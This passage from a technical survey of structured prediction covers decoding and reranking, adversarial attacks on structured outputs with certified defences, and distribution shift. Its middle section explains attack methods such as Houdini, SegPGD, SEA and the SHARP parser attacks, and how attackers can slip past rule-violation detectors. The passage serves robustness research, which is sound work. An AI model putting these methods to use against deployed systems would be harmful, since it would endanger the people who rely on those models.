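| German and English | 37.1 | 23.6 | 34.4 | 38.3 |
| Nepali or Sinhala and English | 24.3 | 21.8 | 26.0 | 28.9 |

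MBR beat beam search where training data were scarce and lost to it where they were plentiful. MBR used METEOR as its utility, which gave it an advantage because METEOR was also the evaluation metric. The last column uses the human translation to pick the sample, so it shows how much a better selection rule could gain.

### Large language models

Empty modes also occur in larger models. Yoshida and colleagues ran exact search on LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and found that the mode was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. The rate was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. Some of the non-empty modes just repeated the prompt. When LLaMA's mode was not empty, the prompt usually asked for a fact with a single answer, which again suggests that empty modes are more likely when many outputs are acceptable. No exact search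 of a newer, much larger model seems to have been published, so we don't know how often such models have empty modes.

In practice, translation systems avoid beams so wide that they make translations worse. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) gives 4 to 10 as the usual beam width in production. The best width also depends on the language. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) translated English into 124 languages with widths of 1 to 7, and about half of the languages benefited from the widest.

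In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) found a related failure when they ran beam search over whole reasoning steps with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When they ranked the steps by the model's own confidence, a beam of four lowered accuracy by 5.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral, and barely changed it for Qwen. When they instead ranked the steps with a separate network trained to judge reasoning, the same beam raised accuracy by 6.2, 8.9 and 3.4 points respectively. Llama's loss could be chance, since its standard error was 3.4 points, but ranking by confidence clearly did not help.

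The proposed mechanism is noise in the scores, not short outputs. The more wrong candidates there are, the more likely it is that one gets a high score by luck. If a correct step is better by Δ and the scores have noise σ, Dalal and colleagues estimate that search helps up to about

n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

candidates. With Δ = σ, that is fewer than three. With Δ = 2.33σ, it is 16, which is what a beam of four compares at each step.

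Voting, also called self-consistency, needs no scores. The model writes several solutions, and the most frequent final answer is chosen. The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of every line of reasoning that leads to it. If the 4,096 good outputs in the earlier example all ended in the same answer, that answer would have 89% of the probability. Voting is MBR with a utility of 1 when two final answers match and 0 otherwise.

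Voting fails when the most common answer is wrong. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested small language models with five samples per question. An idealised rule that always chose correctly whether to vote had 9% to 74% higher relative accuracy than voting every time, and used less than a third of the computation. *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (2026) points out that voting also treats differently worded answers as different. The paper's alternative method scores answers by how close they are in meaning to the consensus, and on average it never did worse than voting.

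Reranking, or best-of-N, uses a separate model to score each candidate and returns the one with the highest score. It can find a good answer that few samples contain, but like beam search, it can also choose a bad answer whose score is too high by chance. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) combines reranking with voting. It repeatedly draws a subset of the samples, takes the top-scoring answer from each subset, and returns the most common of these answers. This significantly improved on reranking in 25 of 30 setups.

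Two good translations of a sentence seldom match exactly, so the choice in translation is usually between reranking and MBR. Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, tested both methods with up to 1,024 candidates per sentence from language models. Reranking takes less compute because it needs only one score per candidate. With one of the models, about 60% of sentences had reached 95% of their possible gain by 128 candidates, but others kept improving. The experiment cannot show which method translates better, because in the main results MBR was evaluated with the same metric it maximised.

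*Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) shows that for many kinds of structured answers, MBR can compute the best answer directly from the samples, often in time proportional to their number, and that this answer need not be one of the samples. For a set of labels under Hamming loss, for example, the best answer contains every label that appears in more than half of the samples, so it can break a rule, as in the road-scene example.

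## Adversarial attacks on structured outputs and certified defences (from 2017)

The failures described so far happen on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can also cause them deliberately, usually by changing an image or recording too slightly for people to notice. Against an ordinary classifier, the attacker only has to change one predicted label.

A structured output gives an attacker more possible goals than a single label does, but attacking it also takes more work. The attacker may want to change one part, such as a single pedestrian in a street scene, change as many parts as possible, or produce a particular false output. The measure that matters to users may have no gradient for the attacker to follow, and one perturbation has to work on many predictions at once. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) point out in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation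 Models* that an image segmenter labels every pixel, so an attack on the whole output must change at least 100,000 predictions with the same small change to the image.

### Robust training before deep networks

Research on this problem began with models that label linked objects jointly. Torkamani (2014), in *Adversarial Structured Output Prediction*, gives the example of web spam. Search engines treated incoming links as a sign of quality, so spammers posted links to their own sites on unrelated blogs. Such manipulation can mislead a model that uses a page's neighbours as evidence about the page. Torkamani and Daniel Lowd had developed one of the earliest training methods that accounted for both an adversary and dependencies between labels.

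Torkamani and Lowd (2014), in *On Robustness and Regularization of Structural Support Vector Machines*, then studied perturbations of the features in a structured support vector machine, which scores each output by a weighted sum of its features. If an attacker can move the difference between the feature vectors of the correct output and a wrong one by a distance of at most δ, the correct output's lead in score shrinks by at most δ × ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. With δ = 0.1 and ‖w‖ = 2, a lead of more than 0.2 is safe. Training against the worst perturbation therefore amounts to penalising large weights, which people already did to prevent overfitting. The result covers only certain kinds of manipulation, and it requires the score to be linear in the weights, which is not true of a deep network.

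### Attacking the measure that matters

Attacks on neural networks usually follow the gradient of a loss, which shows how to change each input value to increase the loss. But a speech recogniser's word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words, has no useful gradient because it stays constant under most tiny changes to the recording and then jumps. The attacker can follow the gradient of the training loss instead, but a higher training loss need not mean more word errors.

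Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, proposed a loss that has a gradient and still depends on the task measure. Let y be the correct output, ŷ a wrong one, s the model's score and ℓ the task loss, such as word error rate. The Houdini loss is

P(γ > s(x, y) − s(x, ŷ)) × ℓ(ŷ, y)

where γ is a random number from a standard normal distribution. Suppose ŷ is a transcript with 40% of its words wrong. If the correct transcript scores 1 higher, the probability is 0.16 and the loss is 0.06. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.2, and if the wrong transcript scores 2 higher, it is 0.39. The loss never exceeds the true task loss of 0.4, but approaches it as the wrong transcript pulls ahead.

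To increase this loss, the attack lowers the correct output's score and raises the wrong one's, in both cases in proportion to

e^(−d²/2) × ℓ(ŷ, y)

where d is the difference between the two scores. More harmful outputs therefore get a stronger push, which fades once the wrong output is well ahead. If the model's prediction is still correct, its task loss is zero and there is nothing to push towards, so the attacker has to supply a wrong output. In the speech attacks that aimed only to cause errors, this was always "Forty Two".

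Cisse and colleagues attacked a speech recogniser whose word error rate was 12% on clean recordings. The table compares Houdini with an attack that uses the recogniser's training loss, at four limits on how much the attacker could change the input.

| Limit on the change | Word error rate, training loss | Word error rate, Houdini |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% | 46.5% |
| 0.1 | 29.8% | 66.5% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 85.4% |
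| 0.3 | 68% | 96.1% |

In a listening test, about 100 people could tell 53.7% of the altered recordings from the originals, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Google Voice, which the attackers could not inspect, also mistranscribed some of the recordings. For example, it transcribed "Her bearing was graceful and animated" as "Mary was grateful then admitted". Cisse and colleagues show that the attack can transfer to another system, but they give too few examples to estimate how often it does.

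Houdini had a similar advantage in pose estimation, where a model locates a person's joints in a photograph. In 100 steps, it reduced the share of correctly located joints from 89.4% to 0.57%, while an attack on the training loss reduced it to 24.1%. In segmentation, Houdini halved the score with a perturbation about 30% less noticeable than the one required when attacking the training loss.

Forcing a model to produce a particular false output is harder than causing any error, and the difficulty depends on the domain. Cisse and colleagues made a pose estimator report that a standing person was lying down, and made a segmentation model outline a cartoon character in a street scene. In these targeted segmentation attacks, the final perturbations made with Houdini were no less noticeable than those made with the training loss. With speech, they usually got a wrong transcript but not the one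 they wanted, unless the target sounded like the original. For "a great saint saint Francis Xavier", they aimed for "a green thank saint frenzier" and got "a green thanked saint fredstus savia".

### Pixels that are already wrong

The standard attack on image models is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeatedly moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that increases the loss, then clips any value that has moved further than a set limit, often 8/255 (8 brightness levels out of 255). For segmentation, the loss is the average over all pixels of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the pixel's correct class.

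This average can direct most of the attack's effort to pixels that the model already labels wrongly, where more error achieves nothing. With two classes, the size of a pixel's gradient at the model's output is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. A correctly labelled pixel with p = 0.9 therefore contributes 0.1, while a wrongly labelled one with p = 0.01 contributes 0.99. A classifier with a single label doesn't have this problem, because the attack can stop as soon as the label changes.

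Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, reweight the two groups of pixels. At step t of T, their attack maximises

(1 − λ) × (loss on correct pixels) + λ × (loss on wrong pixels), with λ = (t − 1) / 2T

In an attack of 100 steps, λ starts at 0, so only the pixels the model still classifies correctly count. By step 51, λ is 0.25 and correct pixels count three times as much as wrong ones, and by the end the two groups count almost equally. Ignoring the wrong pixels throughout works less well, because some of them become correct again while the attack targets the others. With the same number of steps, SegPGD did more damage than PGD to both ordinary models and models trained to resist attacks.

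Croce and colleagues used losses that reduce a pixel's influence in other ways. One is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions, whose gradient vanishes as p, the probability of the correct class, approaches zero. This shifts the attack's effort to pixels that are still correct. In an attack on a classifier it would be a serious flaw, because the attack could never change a confident wrong answer into the one the attacker wants. Another loss drops wrong pixels, and a third also gives rare classes more weight. Their Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) runs all three and keeps the most damaging result. Each run starts with twice the permitted perturbation and then shrinks it, since attacks that stayed within the limit from the start sometimes got stuck.

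### How much robustness survived better attacks

The main defence is adversarial training. Each training step attacks the current model and then trains it to give the correct output for the attacked input. With k attack steps per training step, this takes about k + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training.

An early version of adversarial training for segmentation, called DDC-AT, seemed to work. The table shows how one DDC-AT model scored under successively stronger attacks with a limit of 8/255, combining measurements by Gu and colleagues and by Croce and colleagues. The images come from PASCAL VOC, a photograph dataset with 20 object classes and a background class. The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the number of pixels correctly assigned to each class by the number that have that class in the prediction, the correct answer or both, then averages over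 classes.

| Attack | mIoU |
|---|---|
| None | 75.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 28.5% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 10.5% |
| SegPGD, 300 steps | 1.3% |
| SEA | 0.0% |

The model was the same, so the 28.5% reflected the weakness of the attack. Gu and colleagues trained their own models with SegPGD, and these did better than DDC-AT against 100 steps of PGD, with one keeping an mIoU of 19.2%.

The robustness reported for adversarially trained segmentation models didn't hold up either. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) retrained these models because the originals were not public. They then attacked each image in ten ways and kept the most successful result. Every model trained on batches that were half clean and half attacked, including DDC-AT and the SegPGD models, scored close to zero on every measure.

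Their results also show why a single attack is a poor test of robustness. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, a DDC-AT model scored 49.6% on clean images and 45.3% under one of the ten attacks, but 0.02% under all ten together. No attack was the best against every model.

Croce and colleagues retained some robustness by starting adversarial training from an image classifier that was already robust. With two attack steps per training step and a limit of 4/255, their model had a pixel accuracy of 86.7% under attack, compared with 2.6% when training started from an ordinary classifier. With five steps, it kept 71.7% at 8/255, and its accuracy on clean images was 92.7%, close to the 93.4% of a model with no defence. Attacks did more damage on ADE20K, a harder dataset, where a similar model's accuracy fell from 70.5% to 26.4% and its mIoU was only 4.9%.

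The 71.7% accuracy overstates the model's robustness. According to Halmosi and colleagues, 74% of the pixels in the PASCAL VOC test images are background, so a program that labelled every pixel "background" would score about 74% under any attack. Its mIoU would be only about 3.5%, though, while the model of Croce and colleagues kept 34.6%, so the model's robustness is real. On object pixels, Halmosi and colleagues measured an accuracy of 53.0% under attack, compared with 86.4% on clean images.

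This protection mainly covers large objects. The usual mIoU pools the pixels of all images before averaging, so large objects dominate each class's score. Halmosi and colleagues also computed the score for each image separately and then averaged. Under attack, the same model had a pooled score of 32.8% but an image-by-image score of 13.2%. In their examples, the attack removed small birds completely from the predicted segmentation but left much of a large bird. In a road scene, the corresponding failure would be a model that still detects a bus but misses the pedestrian behind it.

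Other models trained only on attacked images were robust mostly on background pixels. One, trained with SegPGD, labelled 79.1% of all pixels correctly on clean images and 46.2% under attack. On object pixels alone, its accuracy was 38.5% on clean images and 9.1% under attack, while an ordinary model's was 87.6% on clean images.

### When changing the input changes the right answer

A picture of a bird still shows a bird after a change of a few brightness levels, so an attacker on an image model can assume that the correct output stays the same. But changing a word in a sentence can easily change its correct parse. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "I am a writer" and "I fire a writer", which have different structures, so a parser that gives the second sentence a new parse may be right.

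Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *SHARP*, measured how often replacing words changes the correct answer. They replaced the same proportion of words in sentences for a parser and for a sentiment classifier, and asked people to label the results. The correct answer had changed for about 80% of the parsed sentences but only about 20% of the classified ones. The two experiments used different attack methods, which may explain part of the gap. Restricting the replacements helps, but two earlier attacks with rules designed to preserve sentence structure, such as replacing a word only with one of the same part of speech, still changed the correct parse in 25% and 15% of cases.

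Han and colleagues had dealt with this by using two other parsers as a substitute for the unknown correct answer. An altered sentence counts as a good attack if the two reference parsers agree with each other and disagree with the victim. SHARP scores this as

sim(A, B) + (1 − sim(V, A)) + (1 − sim(V, B))

where V is the victim's parse, A and B are the reference parses, and sim is the share of words on which two parses agree. If the references agree on 90% of words and the victim agrees with each of them on 60%, the score is 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.7. The references must be accurate and must make different mistakes. When Han and colleagues used two copies of the same parser, trained from different random starting points, as references, people found mistakes in 13.6% of the victim's links between words, compared with 18.3% for two different parsers.

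Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network to rewrite sentences, rewarding it for misleading the victim model, for fluency and for keeping the meaning. SHARP, which needs no such training, repeatedly replaces, inserts or deletes a word and keeps promising versions. It chooses new words from a language model's 50 most likely words for that position. For example, it turned "But stocks kept falling" into "And then stocks are falling", which the parser analysed incorrectly.

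The search favours sentences on which the reference parsers agree with each other but not with the victim parser, so human judgements are better evidence that an attack succeeded. Zhang and colleagues had three people with a background in linguistics check 50 sentences from each attack.

| Attack | Parsing, words wrong | Parsing, sentences with an error | Tagging, words wrong | Tagging, sentences with an error |
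|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 23.8% | 70% | 8.1% | 52% |
| SHARP | 38.4% | 93% | 10.4% | 88.7% |

In tagging, SHARP made only about one word in ten wrong, yet nearly nine sentences in ten contained an error.

However, the altered sentences were less natural than the slightly altered images. The judges gave SHARP's sentences 3.65 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning, and one example changed "Buyers stepped in to the futures pit" to "Buyers had stepped in to open futures market". Awkward English may therefore account for part of the measured weakness. The simpler patterns that Zhang and colleagues found are harder to explain this way. The parser failed on all 100 questions of the form "What does [first name] [surname] like?", and on about half of 100 sentences in which they inserted "globally" after a percent sign. It parsed "It is widely expected that they will." correctly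 but failed when they removed the full stop.

Both groups then added attacked sentences to the training data, treating the answer the reference models agreed on as correct. The gains on ordinary text were small. Han and colleagues raised parsing accuracy from 95.42% to 95.63% and tagging accuracy from 97.55% to 97.68%. SHARP raised parsing accuracy from 95.37% to 95.53% and tagging accuracy from 97.55% to 97.76%. In a control experiment by Han and colleagues, adding ordinary sentences on which the two reference parsers agreed raised parsing accuracy to 95.51%, so nearly half of their parsing gain may have come from the additional data rather than the attack.

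The retrained parsers were not much more robust. When Zhang and colleagues attacked theirs again, the share of words parsed wrongly fell from 32.8% to 28.0%, measured against the parses on which the references agreed. Human judges for Han and colleagues found a drop from 18.3% to 17.0%. Sentence quality also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues trained on sentences that were not required to keep the original meaning, accuracy on ordinary text was 94.57%, lower than before any adversarial training.

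### Broken rules as an alarm

An attack that changes some labels but not others can produce an impossible combination. Suppose an attacker wants a road-scene model to report a green traffic light where the light is red. If the perturbation adds "green" but fails to remove "red", the output breaks the rule that a light cannot be both. A detector can therefore work without examples of attacks, by computing how strongly the predicted labels violate the known rules, for example with the semantic loss, and rejecting the input if the violation exceeds a threshold.

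This catches careless attacks better than careful ones. If the perturbation removes "red" as it adds "green", the output satisfies the rule, and this error is more dangerous. An attacker who knows the rules can penalise violations in the attack's objective and search for a false output that obeys them. The rules make this attack harder, since the same perturbation must change more labels together, but they don't prevent it. Halmosi and colleagues mention attacks designed in this way to fool defences that check whether a predicted scene makes sense. Some attacks are hard to detect even though they weren't designed to be. In their pose-estimation experiments, Cisse and colleagues noticed that the false poses still looked plausible, with typical mistakes such as confusing left and right limbs, even when no joint was in the right place.

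False alarms also limit detection based on broken rules. Nearly all predictions of the ROAD-R detectors broke a rule even without an attack, so an alarm for every broken rule would flag nearly all of them. The threshold must be above the level of violations that clean inputs produce, so an attack can go undetected by staying below it. If the decoder forces every output to obey the rules, the detector must check the scores from before that correction.

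### Smoothing and abstention

Since stronger attacks have broken one defence after another, some researchers look for guarantees that cover every perturbation up to a given size, including those nobody has thought of. For large networks, the usual method is randomised smoothing. Instead of classifying an input once, one classifies many copies of it with random noise added and returns the most common label. A small change to the input only slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the winning label has a probability p above one half, no perturbation shorter than

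R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58.

To certify a segmentation, one can apply this to each pixel and let the model abstain where no label has a clear majority. Because p is estimated from a limited number of noisy copies, each guarantee could be false, and keeping all of them reliable requires a larger majority as the number of pixels grows. Suppose one chooses each pixel's candidate label from one set of copies, then labels 100 others. For a single pixel, 66 votes out of 100 are enough to conclude that the candidate has a true majority, with at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If each of 100,000 pixels carried that risk, up to about 100 of the guarantees could be false. Keeping the chance of any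 false guarantee at 0.1% means dividing that 0.1% equally among the pixels, which raises the requirement to 78 votes. With σ = 0.25, this stricter standard also reduces the guaranteed radius for a pixel with all 100 votes from 0.38 to 0.24.

Abstaining on some parts of an output makes it possible to guarantee the others. But results have to include the share of pixels certified as well as the accuracy on them, since a model that certified only a few easy background pixels could be almost perfect on those.

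These radii are also much smaller than the changes made by the attacks above. Changing every value of a 512 × 512 colour image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length about 27.8. A guaranteed radius of 0.58 covers a uniform change of only 0.17/255, less than a fifth of one brightness level. It also covers larger changes confined to a few pixels.

Voting on each part separately can also produce an output that no noisy copy contained. If every noisy output obeys a rule that forbids a pair of labels, the voted output obeys it too, because two labels that each appear in more than half of the copies must appear together in at least one. The voted output can still break other rules. If no label reaches a majority, as can happen in the earlier road-user example, the vote returns a box with no road user.

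### Outputs with a distance

For many structured outputs, voting on whole outputs isn't possible because every noisy copy of the input may give a slightly different one. *Center Smoothing* (2021) replaces the vote with a distance between outputs, such as the number of labels on which they differ. It finds the smallest ball in the output space that contains at least half of the probability of the noisy outputs, and returns the ball's centre. A few outlying outputs don't affect the result, so an attacker has to move most of the outputs to change it.

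The guarantee follows from a short argument. Let c be the centre for the original input, and let R be a radius such that, for every permitted perturbation, the ball of radius R around c still contains more than half of the noisy outputs. Now take a perturbed input whose own smallest ball has centre c′. Its radius is at most R, since the ball around c would already do. One of these balls contains more than half of the outputs and the other at least half, so they must overlap. Some output therefore lies within R of both centres, and by the triangle inequality

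distance(c, c′) ≤ 2R

If R is 2 labels, no permitted perturbation can change the smoothed set of 41 road-scene labels in more than 4 places.

This guarantee covers outputs for which voting on each part would make little sense, as long as the distance between outputs obeys the triangle inequality. But it limits only the total change, so four changed labels may be harmless, or they may turn a red light green and remove a pedestrian. It also doesn't ensure that the original output was correct.

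### Counting what one perturbation can change

Certifying each part of the output separately ignores the attacker's main difficulty, which is having to attack every prediction with the same perturbation. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) calls the number of individually certified parts the naive collective certificate. This number is computed as if the attacker could use a different worst-case input against each part.

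*Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) removes this unrealistic freedom for graph neural networks, which label the nodes of a network, such as linked documents. Each node's label depends only on a limited neighbourhood, called its receptive field. Suppose the attacker can make B changes in total, and let p_n be the smallest number of changes within node n's receptive field for which its individual guarantee no longer holds. The collective certificate is the answer to an optimisation problem:

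minimise, over all ways to distribute the B changes, the number of nodes n with fewer than p_n changes in their receptive field

If six predictions each have p_n = 2 and an attacker can make four changes, the naive certificate guarantees none of the predictions, because four changes near any one of them exceed its guarantee. The number that the collective certificate guarantees depends on how much the predictions' receptive fields overlap.

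| Receptive fields | Predictions that four changes can threaten | Predictions guaranteed to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Six separate fields | 2 | 4 |
| Three fields, each shared by two predictions | 4 | 2 |
| One field shared by all six | 6 | 0 |

When the predictions depend on separate fields, the attacker needs two changes to exceed the guarantee for each prediction, and can do this for only two of them. When all six depend on the same field, the same two changes can exceed every guarantee, and the collective certificate is no better than the naive one. Exceeding a guarantee doesn't mean that an attack exists, so the true number of stable predictions can be higher than the certified number, but never lower.

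The problem becomes harder when the attacker can make several kinds of change, such as adding attributes to a node, deleting them or altering links. A prediction might then tolerate three additions or one deletion but not both. *Collective Robustness Certificates* describes each prediction by the set of smallest combinations of changes that exceed its guarantee. It counts the prediction as threatened only if the changes in its receptive field include at least as many of each kind as one of these combinations. If the exact optimisation takes too long, one can allow fractional changes. This only gives the attacker more options, so the resulting count is still a valid guarantee, though it may be pessimistic.

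Many image segmenters resemble the last row of the table, because every pixel's label can depend on the entire image. *Localized Randomized Smoothing* points out that if the individual guarantees are simple radii around the input, as they usually are, evaluating them together may add nothing to the naive count. The method therefore varies the strength of the noise across the image. An output can tolerate strong noise in distant regions that matter little to it, so its guarantee is larger there. The attacker then has to concentrate changes near each output to threaten it, as with separate receptive fields, even without strict boundaries between the fields.

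## Unfamiliar inputs and unfamiliar output structures (from 2018)

Robustness certificates cover small changes to an input. Much larger changes can occur in ordinary use, without any attacker, because people give models texts, images and tasks unlike those in the training data.

### Three kinds of shift

Structured models face three kinds of distribution shift. The input can be of a new kind, as when a translation system trained on medicine leaflets is given film subtitles. The correct output can be a new combination of familiar parts, or longer than any in training, as when a JSON generator trained on two levels of nesting has to produce five. A digit classifier rarely has this problem, because its training data contained all ten answers. Finally, labels can occur together in new proportions, as when a road-scene model is moved from a city, where nearly all pedestrians are on the pavement,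 to a village with few pavements.

A change in how labels co-occur can hurt a model that predicts labels jointly more than a set of independent classifiers. Suppose that in the city 95% of pedestrians are on the pavement and 5% on the road, while boxes of all kinds taken together are split evenly between the two. In the village, the image around one pedestrian favours "road" by 4 to 1. The joint model combines this with its learned odds of 19 to 1 for pedestrians on pavements and gives "pavement" a probability of 19/23, or 83%. An independent classifier for places starts from even odds and gives "road" 80%. The contrast is smaller in practice, because a network that predicts only the place also sees the pedestrian and can learn the same association from the image.

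Few experiments seem to isolate this shift. *Robust Conditional Probabilities* (Wald and Globerson, 2017) depends less on a model of the joint labels by using only what pair frequencies guarantee. Suppose 50% of all boxes are on the pavement, 30% are pedestrians on the pavement, and 30% are moving things on the pavement. Then at least 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 10% are moving pedestrians on the pavement. A model that treats "pedestrian" and "moving" as independent on the pavement would estimate 18%, which may be wrong. The 10% bound holds for every distribution with these pair frequencies, but it can fail in the village, where the pair frequencies differ.

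### Translations unrelated to the source

Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German–English system on 1.1 million pairs of medical sentences and tested it on software texts, laws, the Koran and film subtitles. Given the German for "But be subtle about it", the system wrote that "pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected" in patients with renal impairment. Such output is called a hallucination: it is at least partly fluent, but its content has nothing to do with the source. (Code models invent software packages in a similar way.)

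On medical text the neural system scored 61.5 BLEU, and on the four other domains it averaged 11.7. An older statistical system, which assembles translations from stored phrases, averaged 11.8 on those four domains. But one annotator, who did not know which system had produced each translation, judged 35% of the neural system's out-of-domain translations to be hallucinations, compared with 4% of the statistical system's. On medical text, the rates were 2% and 1%.

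Müller and colleagues point out that a statistical translation system has an explicit mechanism for translating every part of the source sentence. A neural system is a language model of English conditioned on a representation of the German sentence. If that representation is unlike any in training, it may have little influence on the output, and the model then produces typical medical prose.

Unknown words cannot fully explain the drop. The software texts had the largest share of unseen words, 20%, yet the system scored 17.1 on them and only 3.4 on subtitles, where the share was 18%. Harder text explains some of it, since a system trained on all five domains averaged 35.4 on the four non-medical domains, far better than 11.7 but still well below its score on medical text. The most successful remedy also trained the model to recover the source sentence from its own translation, but it lowered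 the hallucination rate only from 35% to 29%.

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that teacher forcing had taught the model to rely too heavily on its own previous words. They used the same data and continued training with minimum risk training, which scores whole translations. For each source sentence x, the model samples four translations, and training minimises their expected loss

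Σ p̃(y′ | x) × Δ(y′, y)

where y is the human translation, Δ is one minus a smoothed BLEU score, and p̃ is the model's probability rescaled to sum to one over the four samples. As in MIXER, the prefixes come from the model itself. The table gives the share of hallucinations on the four unfamiliar domains.

| Training | Beam of 1 | Beam of 4 | Beam of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 28% | 35% | 37% |
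| Followed by minimum risk training | 24% | 29% | 33% |
| Teacher forcing with label smoothing | 27% | 33% | 39% |
| Followed by minimum risk training | 24% | 26% | 32% |

BLEU rose by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the unfamiliar domains with a beam of four. It did not improve on medical text, the familiar domain, so a test on that domain alone would have shown no benefit.

As with MIXER, the changed objective could also explain these gains. For a more direct measurement, Wang and Sennrich took unfamiliar source sentences and compared the probabilities the model gave, word by word, to the correct translation and to a random medical sentence of the same length. The correct translation was clearly more probable only in the first few words. After that, the two were about equally probable, so the later scores would not penalise a wrong start. This also explains why wider beams made matters worse, since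 they keep more wrong starts as candidates. On medical text, the correct translation's early advantage was much larger. Minimum risk training widened the gap at later words, but about four fifths of the hallucinations remained. Exposure bias, whose effect on familiar text is disputed, seems to do more harm on unfamiliar text, though it explains only part of the problem.

### New combinations of familiar parts

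In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) built SCAN to test models on new combinations of familiar words. SCAN pairs 20,910 commands in simplified English with the action sequences they stand for. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. They trained recurrent networks of many sizes and split the commands into training and test sets in several ways.

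| What the test commands required | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| "Turn left" in combinations, after training on it alone | 90.3% |
| 24 to 48 actions, after training on at most 22 | 20.8% |
| "Jump" in combinations, after training on it alone | 1.2% |

The networks recombined parts very well when the test commands were a random sample, reaching about 93% accuracy after training on only 4% of the commands. But a network that had learned "jump", "walk" and "walk twice" could not carry out "jump twice". "Turn left" was easier because its action, LTURN, also occurs in the outputs for commands such as "walk left", so the network had seen it in many contexts. The networks nearly always gave their wrong answer a higher probability than the right one, so the decoder's search did not cause the errors.

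The training data arguably gave the networks no evidence that "jump" behaves like "walk", so Lake and Baroni added some combinations with "jump" to it. With 8 added combinations, accuracy on the remaining ones was 38.3%, and with 32 it was 88.4%. The networks did generalise, but they needed many examples to learn what a person would infer from one.

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) moves the test closer to natural language. The model translates an English sentence into a logical formula. In training, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake". The formula for that sentence represents a hedgehog, a cake and an eating event in which the hedgehog is the agent. The test includes sentences in which "hedgehog" is the object, such as "The baby liked the hedgehog". There are 21 such gaps between the training and test data, with 1,000 test sentences for each. Small transformers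 and recurrent networks trained from scratch got 96% to 99% of ordinary test sentences right, but only 16% to 35% of the sentences that tested these gaps.

Part of that failure may come from notation. COGS names each variable after the position of a word in the sentence, so longer sentences also need unfamiliar variable names. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that three incidental details of the formulas' format strongly affected scores, so COGS may not test meaning alone.

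CFQ, a set of questions with matching database queries, let researchers vary how novel the test examples were. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) split the data so that the training and test sets contained the same elements in similar proportions but combined them differently. This difference in combinations accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length accounted for 11% to 22%. *Improving Compositional Generalization in Classification Tasks via Structure Annotations* (2021) turned CFQ into a yes-or-no task, in which a classifier decides whether a query fits a question. The wrong queries had to include plausible ones generated by trained models, because otherwise the task would have been easy enough to solve without compositional generalisation.

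### Where newer models stand

Pretraining on large amounts of text has closed some of these gaps. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewards an output only if all of it is right, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion.

| Test | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, rewarded | Qwen, fine-tuned | Qwen, rewarded |
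|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer outputs | 11.9% | 18.5% | 18.4% | 22.7% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0% | 71.5% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| CFQ | 81.1% | 83.1% | 78.7% | 80.5% |

On longer SCAN outputs, these models did about as well as the best recurrent network of 2017. COGS scores are far higher than in 2020, but 18 of the benchmark's 21 gaps between training and test put a new word in a familiar structure, and pretraining data probably includes "hedgehog" in every grammatical role. A model that got everything right on those 18 and everything wrong on the other three would score 86%. The reward helped mainly by moving correct answers to the top of the model's ranking. When the models had many attempts per question, the two training methods did about equally well.

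SLOG, a successor to COGS, has 17 categories of new structure, which makes it a harder test of the same ability. In 2023, the original LLaMA and the smaller language model T5 both scored about 40% on it. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) reached 90.7% with a parser in which a neural network assigns each word a grammatical type and fixed rules combine the types. The table compares the two approaches on nesting.

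| Nested structure | LLaMA, depth 3 | LLaMA, depth 5–12 | Wei's parser, depth 3 | Wei's parser, depth 5–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the ball in the bottle on the table" | 98.9% | 20.6% | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| "Emma said that Noah knew that …" | 98.1% | 12.1% | 81.9% | 64.8% |
| Clauses embedded in the middle of others | 50.7% | 0.0% | 100% | 99.3% |

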